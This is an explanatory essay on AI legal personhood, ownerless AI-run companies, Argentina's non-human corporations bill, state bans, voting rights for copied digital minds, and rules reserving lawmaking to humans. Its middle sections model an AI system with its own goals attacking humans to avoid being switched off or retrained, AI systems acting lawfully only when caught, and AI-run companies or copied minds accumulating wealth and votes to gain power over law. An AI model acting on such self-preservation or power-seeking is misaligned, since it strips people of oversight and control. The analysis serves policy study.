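A legislature can create a new kind of legal person by statute, as New Zealand's did for the Whanganui River. This is the most open route, because legislators have to vote for it and can attach conditions.

A court can also extend personhood by analogy. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, declared a chimpanzee named Cecilia a non-human legal person and ordered her move from a zoo to a sanctuary. The next year an Indian high court relied on older rulings that treat Hindu idols as legal persons, and extended the status to the Ganges and Yamuna rivers. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months. A judge could extend personhood from companies to AI systems in the same way, but Kalantry knew of no court that had done so. American courts have refused to accept an AI system as an inventor or as the sole author of a picture. But they were interpreting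 patent and copyright statutes, and didn't decide whether an AI system could be a legal person for other purposes.

An AI system might also get the use of a company without any new law. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, set out the argument in a series of articles from 2014. It relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. The steps are:

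1. A woman sets up an LLC with herself as its only member.
2. She signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever an AI system decides, within the law.
3. She adds a term that the company will continue even if it has no members.
4. She transfers some money and the AI system to the company.
5. She resigns as a member.

The company has no owner, but it is still a legal person with rights. The AI system has no rights of its own but controls the company much as a board of directors would.

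The central question is whether an operating agreement can keep a limited liability company (LLC) in existence after it has no members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The act also lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change. The 90-day rule isn't on that list, so Bayern concludes that an agreement can override it.

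Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI liability, disputes this reading of the statutes. The act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear what keeps the agreement in force once the last member leaves. A judge might also doubt that legislators who wrote a rule about members meant to allow a company that never has any. Bayern's fallback is to set up two LLCs and make each the only member of the other, so each has a member even though no human belongs to either. A court could disregard the arrangement as a sham, but only if someone discovered it and asked the court to do so.

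Practical obstacles may matter more than the wording of the act. The US tax authority generally requires a company applying for a tax number to name a human who controls it, and banks must identify one before they open an account. Big American companies are usually corporations rather than LLCs, and in Delaware, where many of them register, every director of a corporation must be human. But a director can sign whatever the AI system proposes without reading it. She will probably read what she signs if she could lose her savings over a bad decision, but probably not if she is paid $500 a year for the use of her name and carries no real risk.

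Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, expects AI-run companies to arise even if most governments oppose them. States and countries compete for company registrations, and a company registered in one place can usually do business in others, so AI-run companies would need only one government to allow them.

### Argentina's non-human corporations

On 4 June 2026, Argentina's President Javier Milei outlined a plan in the *Financial Times* to attract AI companies by offering no AI regulation, low taxes and a new kind of company. *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, from PYMNTS, describes the plan. AI agents or robots would run these "non-human corporations", and Futurism quotes Milei as saying that "human shareholders may participate, but are not required".

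The bill, which the government had sent to Congress on 29 May, is more cautious than the article. It would replace a 1972 companies law and deals mostly with ordinary business matters such as electronic signatures and mergers. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, describes two provisions relevant to AI. A company could do all its business through AI agents, with no employees, if it put the word "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a type of company that runs on a blockchain, a shared digital record that no single party controls. The company's owners would hold digital tokens instead of shares.

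Articles 258 to 265 of the bill require human administrators to manage the blockchain company, even though it sounds like the more independent of the two. A human promoter has to found it and is personally liable for its obligations until it is properly registered. Where money-laundering rules apply, it also needs a human compliance officer, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). The company would pay from its own assets for any damage its software caused. Regulators could ask how the software works but would need a court order to see trade secrets.

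ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI. Strictly, the company would be the legal person and the AI system would run it. This may make little difference to the AI system's power, because it could use the company's property and right to sue, subject to any limits the humans insisted on.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that Milei's plan would remove the accountable human whom company law exists to provide. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. The government replied on the website of the Presidencia de la Nación that legal personhood simply lets an organisation have its own assets and gathers its legal relationships in one place. Milei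 added that regulators would find a named company easier to deal with than software that belonged to nobody in particular.

Milei has a point, since a registered company has an address, accounts and assets that a court can seize. But these benefits are no reason to make human shareholders optional, because a regulator could get them by requiring every AI agent to have a human or corporate owner.

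The Senate has been unenthusiastic. Its first committee hearing, on 24 June, ended without a report, according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026). On 20 August, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government would amend the bill. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible human or legal person. El Día took this to mean that a company without humans was no longer possible, but the responsible legal person might be another company. To rule out companies without humans, the law would then have to require a human in the second company too.

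At the end of August the governing party was still negotiating changes to win votes, according to Beraza's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (2026). The proposal was still only a bill in September, when, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026), Milei was in New York promising AI companies "limited liability". A separate proposal in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, would modernise the same law but make identifiable human beings responsible.

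### From owning property to changing the law

Suppose an AI system runs a delivery company that no human owns, and a state passes a law requiring a human to approve every dismissal of a courier. The company could respond as any other company would, by suing, spending money on politics, or both.

A company run by an AI system would probably have standing to challenge a law that raises its costs. American courts treat companies as persons under the constitutional guarantees of due process and equal protection, so the company could argue that the law is unconstitutional. A judge would still decide, and most such arguments would fail. But the company could choose which laws to challenge and when, which would give it some influence over the questions courts consider. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, has persuaded judges to block several state laws on social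 media. Brakel expects AI systems with rights to challenge even modest safeguards, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content.

A company can appear in a US federal court only through a licensed lawyer. An AI-run company would therefore need at least one human to take its case, and lawyers face penalties for frivolous claims. However, lawyers seldom turn away paying clients just because they distrust them.

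Wealth would matter more over time. Human owners withdraw profits from a company and spend them, and they eventually die. Suppose two companies each start with $10 million and earn 5% a year after inflation. If the owners of one withdraw four-fifths of each year's profit, it has about $16 million after 50 years. An ownerless company that withdraws nothing has about $115 million. Universities and charitable foundations also build up wealth for generations, but American charities, unlike businesses, can't campaign for or against candidates.

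The US Supreme Court gave companies much of that freedom in two rulings, each by five votes to four. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), a bank wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax, but Massachusetts law stopped companies from spending money on most referendums. The court struck the law down because it thought the Constitution protected this kind of speech, which voters have an interest in hearing, whether the speaker was a company or a human. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), it struck down a ban on companies' independent election spending, which is spending not coordinated with a candidate. The majority described companies as associations of citizens, who don't lose their right to speak when they organise.

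These two lines of reasoning can lead to different results when no human belongs to the company. An ownerless company isn't an association of citizens, so that part of *Citizens United* doesn't protect it. The reasoning in *Bellotti* might still protect it, because voters can learn something from an advertisement whoever paid for it. The law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that theories of free speech centred on listeners could cover the output of AI systems for this reason. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested a narrower view in a 2024 case about social media. She asked whether a platform that leaves its decisions about content to an AI system is still expressing a human's choice, and thought the answer might affect the platform's constitutional protection.

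No court has had to decide whether the existing rulings that protect company spending cover a company without humans. If the company still has human shareholders, those rulings very probably protect its spending even when an AI system picks the targets. The shareholders could then gain influence as well as the AI system, depending on whether they check how it spends their money.

Some limits would apply to any company. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, and the ban still stands. Federal law also bars foreign citizens who are not permanent residents from spending money to elect or defeat candidates. Two temporary residents challenged this rule, and a federal court upheld it in 2011 because a country may reserve self-government to its own political community. The Supreme Court affirmed without giving reasons. A legislature could use the same argument to defend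 a ban on AI campaign spending. But the 2011 ruling left foreigners free to advertise about issues, so an AI-run company under a similar ban could still pay for a campaign against a bill.

### The case that rights would make AI systems safer

O'Keefe's "legal actor" would have duties but need not have any rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that humans should, for their own protection, give advanced AI systems private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries.

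One argument about legal personhood concerns AI systems that have their own goals, different from ours, and are strong enough to do serious harm. Such a system has a reason to fear humans, who can switch it off or retrain it, and humans have a reason to fear the system. Each side may then want to strike first, even if neither would gain much from a conflict.

| What the humans do | AI system attacks | AI system holds back, no trade | AI system holds back, with trade |
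|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Attack | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without trade, the AI system does better by attacking whatever the humans do. It gets 5 instead of 3 if they hold back, and 1 instead of 0 if they attack. The humans can work this out, so they attack too, and both sides get 1 when they could have had 3. Now suppose the AI system can sell its work and keep the money, and expects this trade to be worth 4 over the years. An attack would end the trade, so if the system expects the humans to hold back, it now gets 7 from peace and only 5 from attacking.

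Trade of this kind needs contracts that a court will enforce, because otherwise the humans could take the work and not pay. Salib and Goldstein think that rights to decent treatment would do less for safety. Honouring those rights would burden humans and bring them little benefit, so an AI system would have less reason to trust humans to do it. Both sides benefit from a contract, so each has a reason to keep dealing with the other.

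Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. As the bottom row of the table shows, an AI system that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The result also depends on how much an attack would gain. If the AI system could take everything humans own, the 5 in the table might be 50, and trade worth 4 wouldn't restrain it. Trade is also worth less to an AI system that can do every job better and more cheaply than people can, although it might still benefit from leaving some work to humans and spending its own time on something else.

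A further objection is that rights-holders usually try to change the law. Salib and Goldstein's list of rights doesn't include the vote, but an AI system with only private-law rights could still contract with and pay a lobbyist, a lawyer and an advertising agency. Companies in the United States followed a similar path, holding property and making contracts long before they won the right to spend money on elections.

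A legislature could try to prevent this by banning political spending by AI systems while leaving their commercial rights in place. That would help, but the safety argument depends on rights that last, because an AI system has little reason to rely on rights that the next parliament might repeal. Rights that are harder to take away give AI systems a stronger reason for peace, but they also come closer to a lasting transfer of power. Salib and Goldstein might answer that humans would willingly keep the rights in place because trade made them richer. But people would then depend on AI systems for much of their income, and a legislature that depended on AI systems for tax revenue would listen to them even if they did no lobbying.

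### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have already banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first ban in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, in a law aimed mainly at environmentalism and animal rights. It denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since become the fourth state with a ban, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Utah's law also denies personhood to land, plants, the weather and atmospheric gases.

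The state bans on AI personhood have little immediate effect because AI systems already had no legal rights in these states. The bans mainly stop judges from recognising an AI system as a person by analogy, which closes one of the lawful routes and leaves the decision to the legislature.

The sponsors of the Idaho and Utah laws had a simple idea of personhood. Tammy Nichols, who introduced the Idaho bill, said that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". A Utah sponsor told his colleagues that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Kalantry, who questioned both of them, concludes that they take human genetics as the test. But both laws expressly keep companies, which have no genes, as legal persons. A legislator could defend that exception on the grounds that companies consist of people and serve them. That defence would be hard to apply to an AI-run company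 without members, a case neither sponsor seems to have considered.

Kalantry also opposes AI personhood, for a better reason. If an AI system is a person, someone it injures may be able to sue only the system, not the company that made it. If an AI agent with $50,000 did $2 million in damage, the victim could recover at most 2.5% of her loss. A law could require the agent to carry insurance, but nobody yet knows how much would be enough. Courts can sometimes hold the people behind a company liable, but they rarely do. Brakel fears that businesses would hand their riskiest decisions to AI entities and let those entities fail when things went wrong.

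California forbids defendants to argue that an AI system acted autonomously. This keeps the developer or user in court, but the victim may still have to prove that somebody was careless. AI Frontiers sees this as a reason to keep personhood available. If an agent does harm that no human intended or could have foreseen, it may be hard to find a human at fault, and the agent's own money might be all the victim could recover. A legislature could instead make developers pay for the damage whether or not they were careless, which AI Frontiers accepts as a possible answer for present systems.

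Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further. They would declare AI systems non-sentient and list what they can't do, such as marry, own property or hold office in a company. AI Frontiers objects that a legislature can't settle a scientific dispute about consciousness by voting on it, and that the bans treat very different rights alike. A status that only made an AI system liable for harm would be much less dangerous than one that let it vote, particularly since a company could make thousands of copies of the system. AI Frontiers would prefer narrow bans, such as on voting or access to bank accounts, and small trials of limited legal status.

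Laws are hard to undo once they pass, which is an argument against banning AI personhood but a stronger one against granting it. A state can repeal an ordinary ban by a majority vote, and no AI system would lose money or go to court over the repeal. If a state grants rights and later tries to revoke them, the AI systems will have property, lawyers and a reason to resist. A ban therefore seems the safer default while the effects of personhood are unknown. But bans would have a serious drawback if some AI systems turned out to be conscious, because they might delay protection against cruelty. A state could pass that protection without granting personhood, as states already do for animals.

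Public opinion favors the bans. In a June 2026 poll of registered American voters, which Brakel cites, 77% thought that humans should always treat AI as a tool under their control. Only 11% thought that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The poll combined rights and personhood, so it can't show how many people would accept one narrow right, such as a right to hold money to pay damages.

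The bans in force don't clearly stop an AI system from running a company. AI Frontiers notes that they don't address whether a non-person may run one, and suggests that somebody might try. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from corporate office, but a human director could still sign what an AI system decided. States generally recognise companies registered elsewhere, so an AI-run company registered under a more permissive law could probably own a warehouse in Idaho and sue the state over its taxes.

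## Votes and public office for digital minds

A company run by AI might sue a state over its taxes, but it can't vote for the legislators who set them. Giving AI systems the franchise, the right to vote in public elections, would hand them formal authority over law, and a legislature could do it lawfully. The case for doing so concerns digital minds, meaning computer systems that have, or might have, experiences or interests of their own. It has three steps:

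1. Anyone who is subject to a law, or affected by it, should have a say in it.
2. Some digital minds may have interests and be subject to law.
3. Those digital minds should therefore have a say.

### Affected by the law or subject to it

"Affected" covers far too many people. The data-theft law affects a customer in Peru whose address is stolen, though she may never visit the country that passed it. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that including everyone affected would give everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. The principle might even cover viruses and chess programs, which behave as if they had goals that a law could help or hinder. Its supporters can reply that only beings with feelings or desires have relevant interests. That excludes the chess program but includes small children and many animals.

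"Subject to the law" is narrower, because the customer in Peru doesn't have to obey the data-theft law. But a tourist has to obey the speed limit and a ten-year-old in England can face criminal charges, and neither can vote. Voting rights for resident foreigners vary between and within countries. New Zealand lets permanent residents vote in national elections after a year. In the United Kingdom, Irish citizens and most resident Commonwealth citizens can vote for Parliament, according to *Electoral Law Registration of Electors Research* (2025), but a Brazilian who has paid British taxes for twenty years can't. Existing practice doesn't refute the first premise, because someone who accepts it could conclude that Britain treats the Brazilian unfairly.

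Political theorists who have applied the premise to AI find that whether an AI system qualifies for a vote depends on what "subject to the law" means. On the weakest reading, it means being a legal person. A legislature could then qualify any AI system for a vote by declaring it a legal person, but every company and the Whanganui River would qualify too. A second reading requires the ability to understand and follow rules, which excludes the river but may include a language model that can read a statute and change its conduct to comply.

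The most demanding reading requires the ability to accept the law as legitimate and to obey it for that reason. O'Keefe's AI henchman, which obeys only when disobedience is too risky, would fail. But it might behave for years exactly like a system that respected the law, and an election official would have no reliable way to tell them apart. No country tests its human voters for this ability either, and many of them obey some laws, such as speed limits, only because they might be caught.

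Whether digital minds have interests is just as hard to establish. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the New York University philosopher argues that people should give an AI system some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it matters. He compares this to drunk driving, which is wrong even if the chance of killing somebody is only one in 1,000. This seems a sensible standard for deciding what not to harm, but it is a much weaker reason to give out votes, because each vote given to a system that turns out to feel nothing dilutes the votes of people, who certainly do feel.

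A being whose interests count need not get a vote. Sebo separates stakeholders, whose interests a government should consider, from participants, who help make the decisions. Children are only stakeholders until they grow up, because adults doubt their judgement. That reason for denying a vote wouldn't apply to a digital mind that had an adult's judgement from its first day. Judgement alone isn't enough for a vote, though, because a system that reasons well about taxes but has no experiences or desires has no interests of its own.

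The argument is therefore most convincing for a digital mind with both interests and judgement. It would resemble an adult foreigner, who has both but isn't a member of the political community. Foreigners can usually apply for citizenship, so a state that permanently excluded such a mind would need some further reason. One possible reason is that digital minds, unlike foreigners, could be created very quickly in very large numbers.

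### From one million copies to a majority

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. A population of digital minds could therefore grow as much in a few years as a human population does in centuries. If every copy had a vote, the copies could become a large majority and control taxes, welfare payments and property law.

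Suppose a country has 160 million human voters and gives the vote to one million digital minds, whose number doubles every month. After n months there are 2ⁿ million of them.

| Months | Digital voters | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.6% |
| 4 | 16 million | 9% |
| 7 | 128 million | 44% |
| 8 | 256 million | 62% |
| 9 | 512 million | 76% |

Digital minds are a majority after eight months. Starting with only 1,000 of them would delay this by ten months. Requiring a three-quarters majority of voters for important changes would delay their control by one month.

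A group that votes together can decide elections even when it is far from a majority. In 2020, Joe Biden's combined margin of about 43,000 votes in three states prevented a tie in the Electoral College, which chooses the US president.

Hardware costs would slow the copying. If each mind cost $50 a month to run, 256 million would cost $12.8 billion a month, which few could afford for long. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, notes that an owner could save money by running minds at a hundredth of normal speed. If costs fell in proportion, the bill would be $128 million a month. Schwitzgebel asks whether a mind that has a hundredth of a person's thoughts in a year should get a hundredth of a vote.

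Giving digital minds the vote might give power to whoever can copy them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that minds could be mass-produced to reliably support any cause. For example, a mining company could make many copies of a mind that sincerely believed in low mining taxes. Each copy would vote freely, and the company would get the result it wanted. Parents also pass on their politics, but raising a voter takes many years, and children often disagree with their parents. Copies can change their views too. Schwitzgebel imagines a scientist whose duplicate stays at home to raise a child, and the two gradually become different people, but eight months may not be long enough for such changes to affect an election.

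Sebo points out that how serious a problem copied digital minds pose for elections depends on what voting is for. If elections pool different people's knowledge, a million identical minds add little more than one, just as ten legislators gain little from asking the same model. If elections add up preferences, each copy has its own life to protect and so its own claim to be counted. Most democracies have never had to choose between these two ideas because humans can't be copied.

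### Five ways to limit the power of copies

Shulman and Bostrom test restrictions on digital minds by imagining humans who could reproduce as easily. A restriction that would be fair to those humans may also be fair to digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit how many they made. If people could clone themselves as adults, constitutions would probably stop the richest person from winning every election by making the most clones.

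One suggestion is that a creator should share its voting power with its copies. In a stricter version, each lineage, meaning an original and everything copied from it, gets a single vote. The great strength of this rule is that nobody gains votes by copying. But in a lineage of 1,000, a copy made twenty years ago, with its own friends and work, might hold a thousandth of a vote, while human identical twins have one each. A thief who made 999 copies of a mind would also reduce the original's vote to a thousandth, unless the rule excluded stolen copies.

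The lineage rule is also easy to evade, because officials would have to decide when a copy is different enough to count as a new mind. Schwitzgebel describes a continuum from exact duplicates to children who blend two parents' features, with adolescent minds from a library in between. A company could make small random changes to each of a million copies and register them all as separate individuals. A rule that recognised only minds trained from scratch would be harder to evade, but it would deny the vote to a genuine digital child.

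A capped share would limit digital voters as a group to a fixed part of the total vote, say 10%. With 160 million human votes, that is about 17.8 million votes, so each of 256 million digital minds would have about 0.07 of a vote. The cap would protect humans from being outnumbered, but it would make every digital mind permanently unequal. It would not protect digital minds from each other, because whoever copies fastest would take over the 10%.

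Digital minds could still decide elections under a 10% cap. If all 17.8 million of their votes go to one candidate, the other needs to win among humans by more than 11 percentage points. No US presidential candidate has won the popular vote by that much since 1984.

Another possibility is a separate chamber, elected by digital minds, that would have to approve new laws. Digital minds could then not gain seats in the human chamber by copying themselves. But each chamber could block the other's bills, so digital minds could veto a limit on copying. Cyprus's 1960 constitution similarly required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot legislators for tax laws, and the two groups soon deadlocked. Digital minds could instead govern their own territory. But many would presumably still work on computers in human countries, where they would have to obey laws they couldn't vote on.

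Limits on copying address the cause of the problem. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas, and bonds that creators would have to post to cover their copies' needs. A bond of $10,000 per copy would make a million copies unaffordable for most people but not for a large company. Schwitzgebel considers letting each mind copy itself only once a year. Even then, the population could grow about a thousandfold in a decade, and digital voters in the example would become a majority after eight years instead of eight months.

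A waiting period before voting would help even less. Schwitzgebel suggests seven years, by analogy with immigrants applying for citizenship. If copying continued at the same rate during the wait, the copies would have a majority after seven years and eight months. *MVP* (2025), which proposes full civil rights for conscious AI systems, would make them wait as long as human children do, but concedes that this only postpones the problem.

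A government would also have to find illegal copies. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor even privately owned computers, because they could contain hidden minds. They suggest a digital inspector that searches a machine, reports any crime and then deletes its memory of everything else. People would still have to trust whoever built the inspector. Copies made abroad could apply to immigrate, so the country would also need to limit their immigration.

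The remaining option is representation without votes. A human official could speak for digital minds in parliament, as two guardians speak for the Whanganui River. This removes the incentive to copy minds to gain votes, and it fits minds that can suffer but can't judge a policy. It is harder to justify for minds that can speak for themselves. In 1820 the philosopher James Mill argued that women needed no vote because their fathers or husbands shared their interests, and few people now find that persuasive. A company that owned digital minds would also have a strong incentive to get its own candidate appointed as their guardian.

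Counting people who cannot vote towards representation can increase the power of those who control them. Before the American Civil War, three-fifths of a state's enslaved population counted towards its seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholders extra power over the people they enslaved. Each state's share of House seats still depends on its number of "persons", including children and foreigners. Schwitzgebel imagines a billionaire who makes a million duplicates the day before the census. If they counted as persons, their state would gain one or two seats.

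Of these remedies, one vote per lineage combined with limits on copying seems the most promising. The limits would leave fewer disputed cases for officials to settle, and the shared vote would reduce the reward for breaking the limits. But digital voters could repeal both if they won a majority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to preserve protections for humans, but people would then be choosing their future fellow voters' opinions, much as the mining company did.

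### The laws that would have to change

The United Kingdom could give digital minds the vote by an ordinary act of Parliament. Voters in parliamentary elections must be Commonwealth or Irish citizens who have reached the minimum age, and Parliament can change those rules by a simple majority in each House. If the House of Lords refused, the Commons could usually pass the bill without its consent after about a year. A later Parliament could reverse the decision just as easily, at least while its members owed their seats mainly to human voters.

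*MVP* claims that redefining "natural person", the legal term for a human being, could be enough to bring AI under every law that uses the term in any G7 country. The new definition would include anything capable of consciousness, selfhood and rational agency. In Britain, this would not give digital minds the vote, because electoral law also requires a particular citizenship, and Parliament would have to change that too. Legislators should still read such a definition carefully, because a bill that never mentions elections could remove one of the obstacles to digital minds voting.

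In the United States, the states largely decide who votes. Under the Constitution, anyone who can vote for the larger house of a state's legislature can also vote for Congress. A state could therefore try to give digital minds the vote by changing its own law, though many states would first have to amend their constitutions. Congress made it a crime in 1996 for foreigners to vote in federal elections, so a digital mind would probably also need citizenship to vote in those. The Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to persons "born or naturalized" in the country, and courts would have to decide whether either word could apply to software.

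A federal constitutional amendment would settle the matter. The usual route requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then approval by 38 of the 50 states. A constitutional ban would need the same majorities, so opponents of digital votes could not easily stop individual states from allowing them.

Germany has the strongest barrier of the three. Its constitution, the Basic Law, derives all state authority from "the people", and in 1990 the Constitutional Court held that this meant German citizens. It struck down two states' laws letting foreigners vote in local elections. Two years later, Germany amended the Basic Law so that citizens of other European Community countries could vote locally.

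Amending Germany's Basic Law to let digital minds vote would need the support of two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Even then, the amendment might be invalid, because the Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects its core principles of democracy and human dignity. The Constitutional Court would have to decide whether this one did. Opponents could argue that mass-produced voters would destroy democracy, while supporters could argue that a democracy must include everyone it governs.

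### Companies that already vote

Companies already have a role in elections in the City of London, the capital's financial district, which has its own council. Non-resident voting ended everywhere else in England in 1969, according to the BBC's *The City*. Parliament extended the City's business vote in 2002, after John McDonnell, a Labour member, had objected that the bill violated "one person, one vote" (Hansard, 2001). In 2024 the City had more than 13,700 business voters and about 6,500 resident voters.

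Under the *City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002*, a company with premises in the City appoints people to vote rather than voting itself. The number depends on the size of its workforce there. It gets one voter for up to five workers, one more for each further five up to 50, and one for each 50 after that, so a company with 250 workers appoints 14. An appointee must normally have worked there for the company for the past year, though directors qualify without working at the office daily. The ballot is secret, and Wright explains in *Limited competition in City of London elections this year* that appointees vote as individuals.

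A company run by AI could use this system only through humans. Somebody must be physically present for the company to occupy its premises, and software can't be an appointed voter because voters need a qualifying citizenship. If the company had one human director who had served for a year and used its office, it could probably appoint her as a voter. The AI system could choose a director whose opinions suited it, but it couldn't check how she voted.

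An AI system with money could get more voters by dividing its business, as a human owner already can. One company with 100 workers appoints 11 voters, while 100 companies with one worker each appoint 100. Dividing the business would also avoid the duty to try to make appointments reflect the workforce, which applies only to companies that appoint more than one voter. But each company would need its own premises and a different human voter, since nobody can vote twice. The City's 25 wards average about 800 voters each, so 100 voters could matter a good deal.

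A few towns in Delaware go further and give the vote to the company itself. In Fenwick Island, companies and trusts that own property can vote in municipal elections. A human normally casts the ballot under a power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to act for another. This human is supposed to follow the company's instructions, whereas a City of London voter makes up her own mind. No AI system is known to have voted this way, but one that controlled a company that owned a house there could probably decide the company's vote if it found a human to sign the document and fill in the ballot.

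Companies are also easy to multiply. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, one man reportedly voted 31 times, once for each company he managed that owned property. The city later ended company voting. In 2023 the town of Seaford asked the state legislature for permission to introduce it, but the bill stalled in the Senate after passing the lower house. To get 31 votes in Fenwick Island, an AI system would need to own 31 properties through separate companies, and the votes would give it some influence over matters such as parking and building permits. Company voting in these towns would give an AI system little power over law in general, but it shows that a legislature can give votes to non-humans without anyone first deciding whether they have interests.

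### AI systems as candidates

Candidates usually have to meet similar conditions to voters. A candidate for the City of London's council, for example, must be an adult with a qualifying citizenship and hold an old civic status called the Freedom of the City, according to the City of London Corporation's *Common Council elections FAQ*. An AI system doesn't meet the first condition, so the people behind "AI candidates" have put a human on the ballot.

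In 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, with a robot on his posters and a promise to let AI guide policy. He came third with about 4,000 votes. Denmark's Synthetic Party, whose figurehead was a chatbot called Leader Lars, failed to collect the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed to enter the 2022 national election.

The clearest official ruling came from Wyoming in 2024. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne and promised that VIC, a chatbot he had built on an OpenAI model, would make the decisions. Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, objected that only a qualified elector could run for office and a chatbot was not one. Local officials kept Miller on the ballot as a human candidate. This was consistent with Gray's reading of the law, but it left Miller free to follow VIC's advice if he won. He got 327 votes out of about 11,000.

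That same year, the British businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament as "AI Steve" and won 179 votes. He planned to have a chatbot talk to constituents and gather their views, and then to vote in Parliament as they wished. Endacott was legally the candidate and would have been the member, but his plan would have given real authority to the constituents who took part and to whoever designed the system that summarised their opinions.

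Election officials can check a candidate's age and citizenship, but not who will make the decisions after the election. Miller was open about his plan to let a chatbot, VIC, make his decisions as mayor, so voters could reject it. But they could not have held him to it, because an elected mayor is free to ignore a chatbot. A successor could also switch it off. During the campaign, OpenAI cut off VIC's access to its model for breaking the company's rules on political use. If this had happened after Miller won, a private company would have removed the city's chosen decision-maker without an election.

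## Rules that reserve lawmaking and judging to humans

Legislatures and courts are now writing rules about the use of AI in their own work. Several of these, like Wyoming's rule on who can run for office, establish who formally signs off on a decision but leave open who actually makes it.

Some rules require people to disclose that they used AI. Others require a human to approve the result, or to do the reasoning behind it. The strictest rules ban AI from a task.

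| What the rule requires | Protects formal authority? | Protects real authority? | How to comply and still lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No | Only if readers then check more carefully | Label everything, until nobody notices the labels |
| A human signature | Yes | No | Sign without reading |
| Human reasoning | Yes | Yes, if somebody can verify the reasoning | Have the AI system write the reasons too |
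| No use of AI | Yes | Against AI drafts, but less against AI suggestions | Take an idea from a chatbot and reword it |

European Commission staff must never directly copy a generative model's output into public documents, especially legally binding ones, according to The Brussels Times' *Artificial intelligence*. An official who pastes an exception written by a chatbot into a regulation breaks this rule, but she complies if she rewrites the exception in her own words, even though the regulation has the same effect.

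### California's proposed amendment

Maggy Krell, a member of California's State Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state's constitution on 7 December 2026 to reserve lawmaking to humans. The amendment would invalidate any law if AI had "replaced" human decisions in making it. Krell had not introduced it by 5 December, so its wording could still change.

At least 54 of the Assembly's 80 members and 27 of the 40 senators would have to vote for the amendment, and then a majority of voters would have to approve it in a referendum. An ordinary statute on AI drafting would be much easier to pass, but the legislature could repeal it with another statute, possibly one that an AI system wrote. An amendment would bind the legislature and be harder to change than ordinary law, which lawyers call entrenchment. Entrenchment would also make a badly worded amendment hard to correct.

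Ryan Calo, who warned that lawmakers might never learn to draft, objects that such a line needs precision. Suppose California enacts the data-theft law after an ordinary debate and vote. Its text could have come about in any of these ways:

1. The sponsor asks ChatGPT for a bill that makes companies report data thefts but spares small ones, and introduces what it writes. The model picks the threshold of 50 and the word "workers".
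2. The sponsor and her staff settle the threshold, the definition and the penalty in a meeting, and Claude turns their notes into clauses.
3. An aide asks a chatbot whom to exempt, accepts its first suggestion without considering any other, and writes the clause himself.

Whether the law is valid depends on what "replaced" means.

| How the text came about | No human voted | AI wrote the words | AI made a choice that nobody weighed |
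|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes the bill from one request | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Staff decide and Claude writes | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| An aide rewords a chatbot's exemption | Valid | Valid | Invalid |

If only the vote matters, the amendment would strike down none of these laws. A test based on who wrote the words would strike down the bill the sponsor had thought through but uphold the text the aide hadn't. The last reading comes closest to describing real authority, but to apply it a court would have to find out what people had considered, perhaps years earlier. Even if the sponsor didn't choose the exemption, committee members might have discussed it and decided to keep it, so humans would still have made the choice.

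California's courts have traditionally accepted the signed text of a statute as proof that the legislature passed it properly, so the amendment would probably have to require them to look beyond that text. Detection software wouldn't settle a dispute, because it analyses wording and can't show who made the decisions. Every company fined under the law would have a reason to demand the aide's chat history, and people who had relied on the law for ten years could find that it had never been valid.

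A more precise amendment might require the sponsor, before the vote, to file a record of the bill's main choices (including the missing penalty), the alternatives she considered, and her reasons. A court would only have to check that the record covered the disputed clause. An AI system could write the record too, but a sponsor who had to defend it in committee would take a risk by not reading it.

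### What parliaments ask of their members

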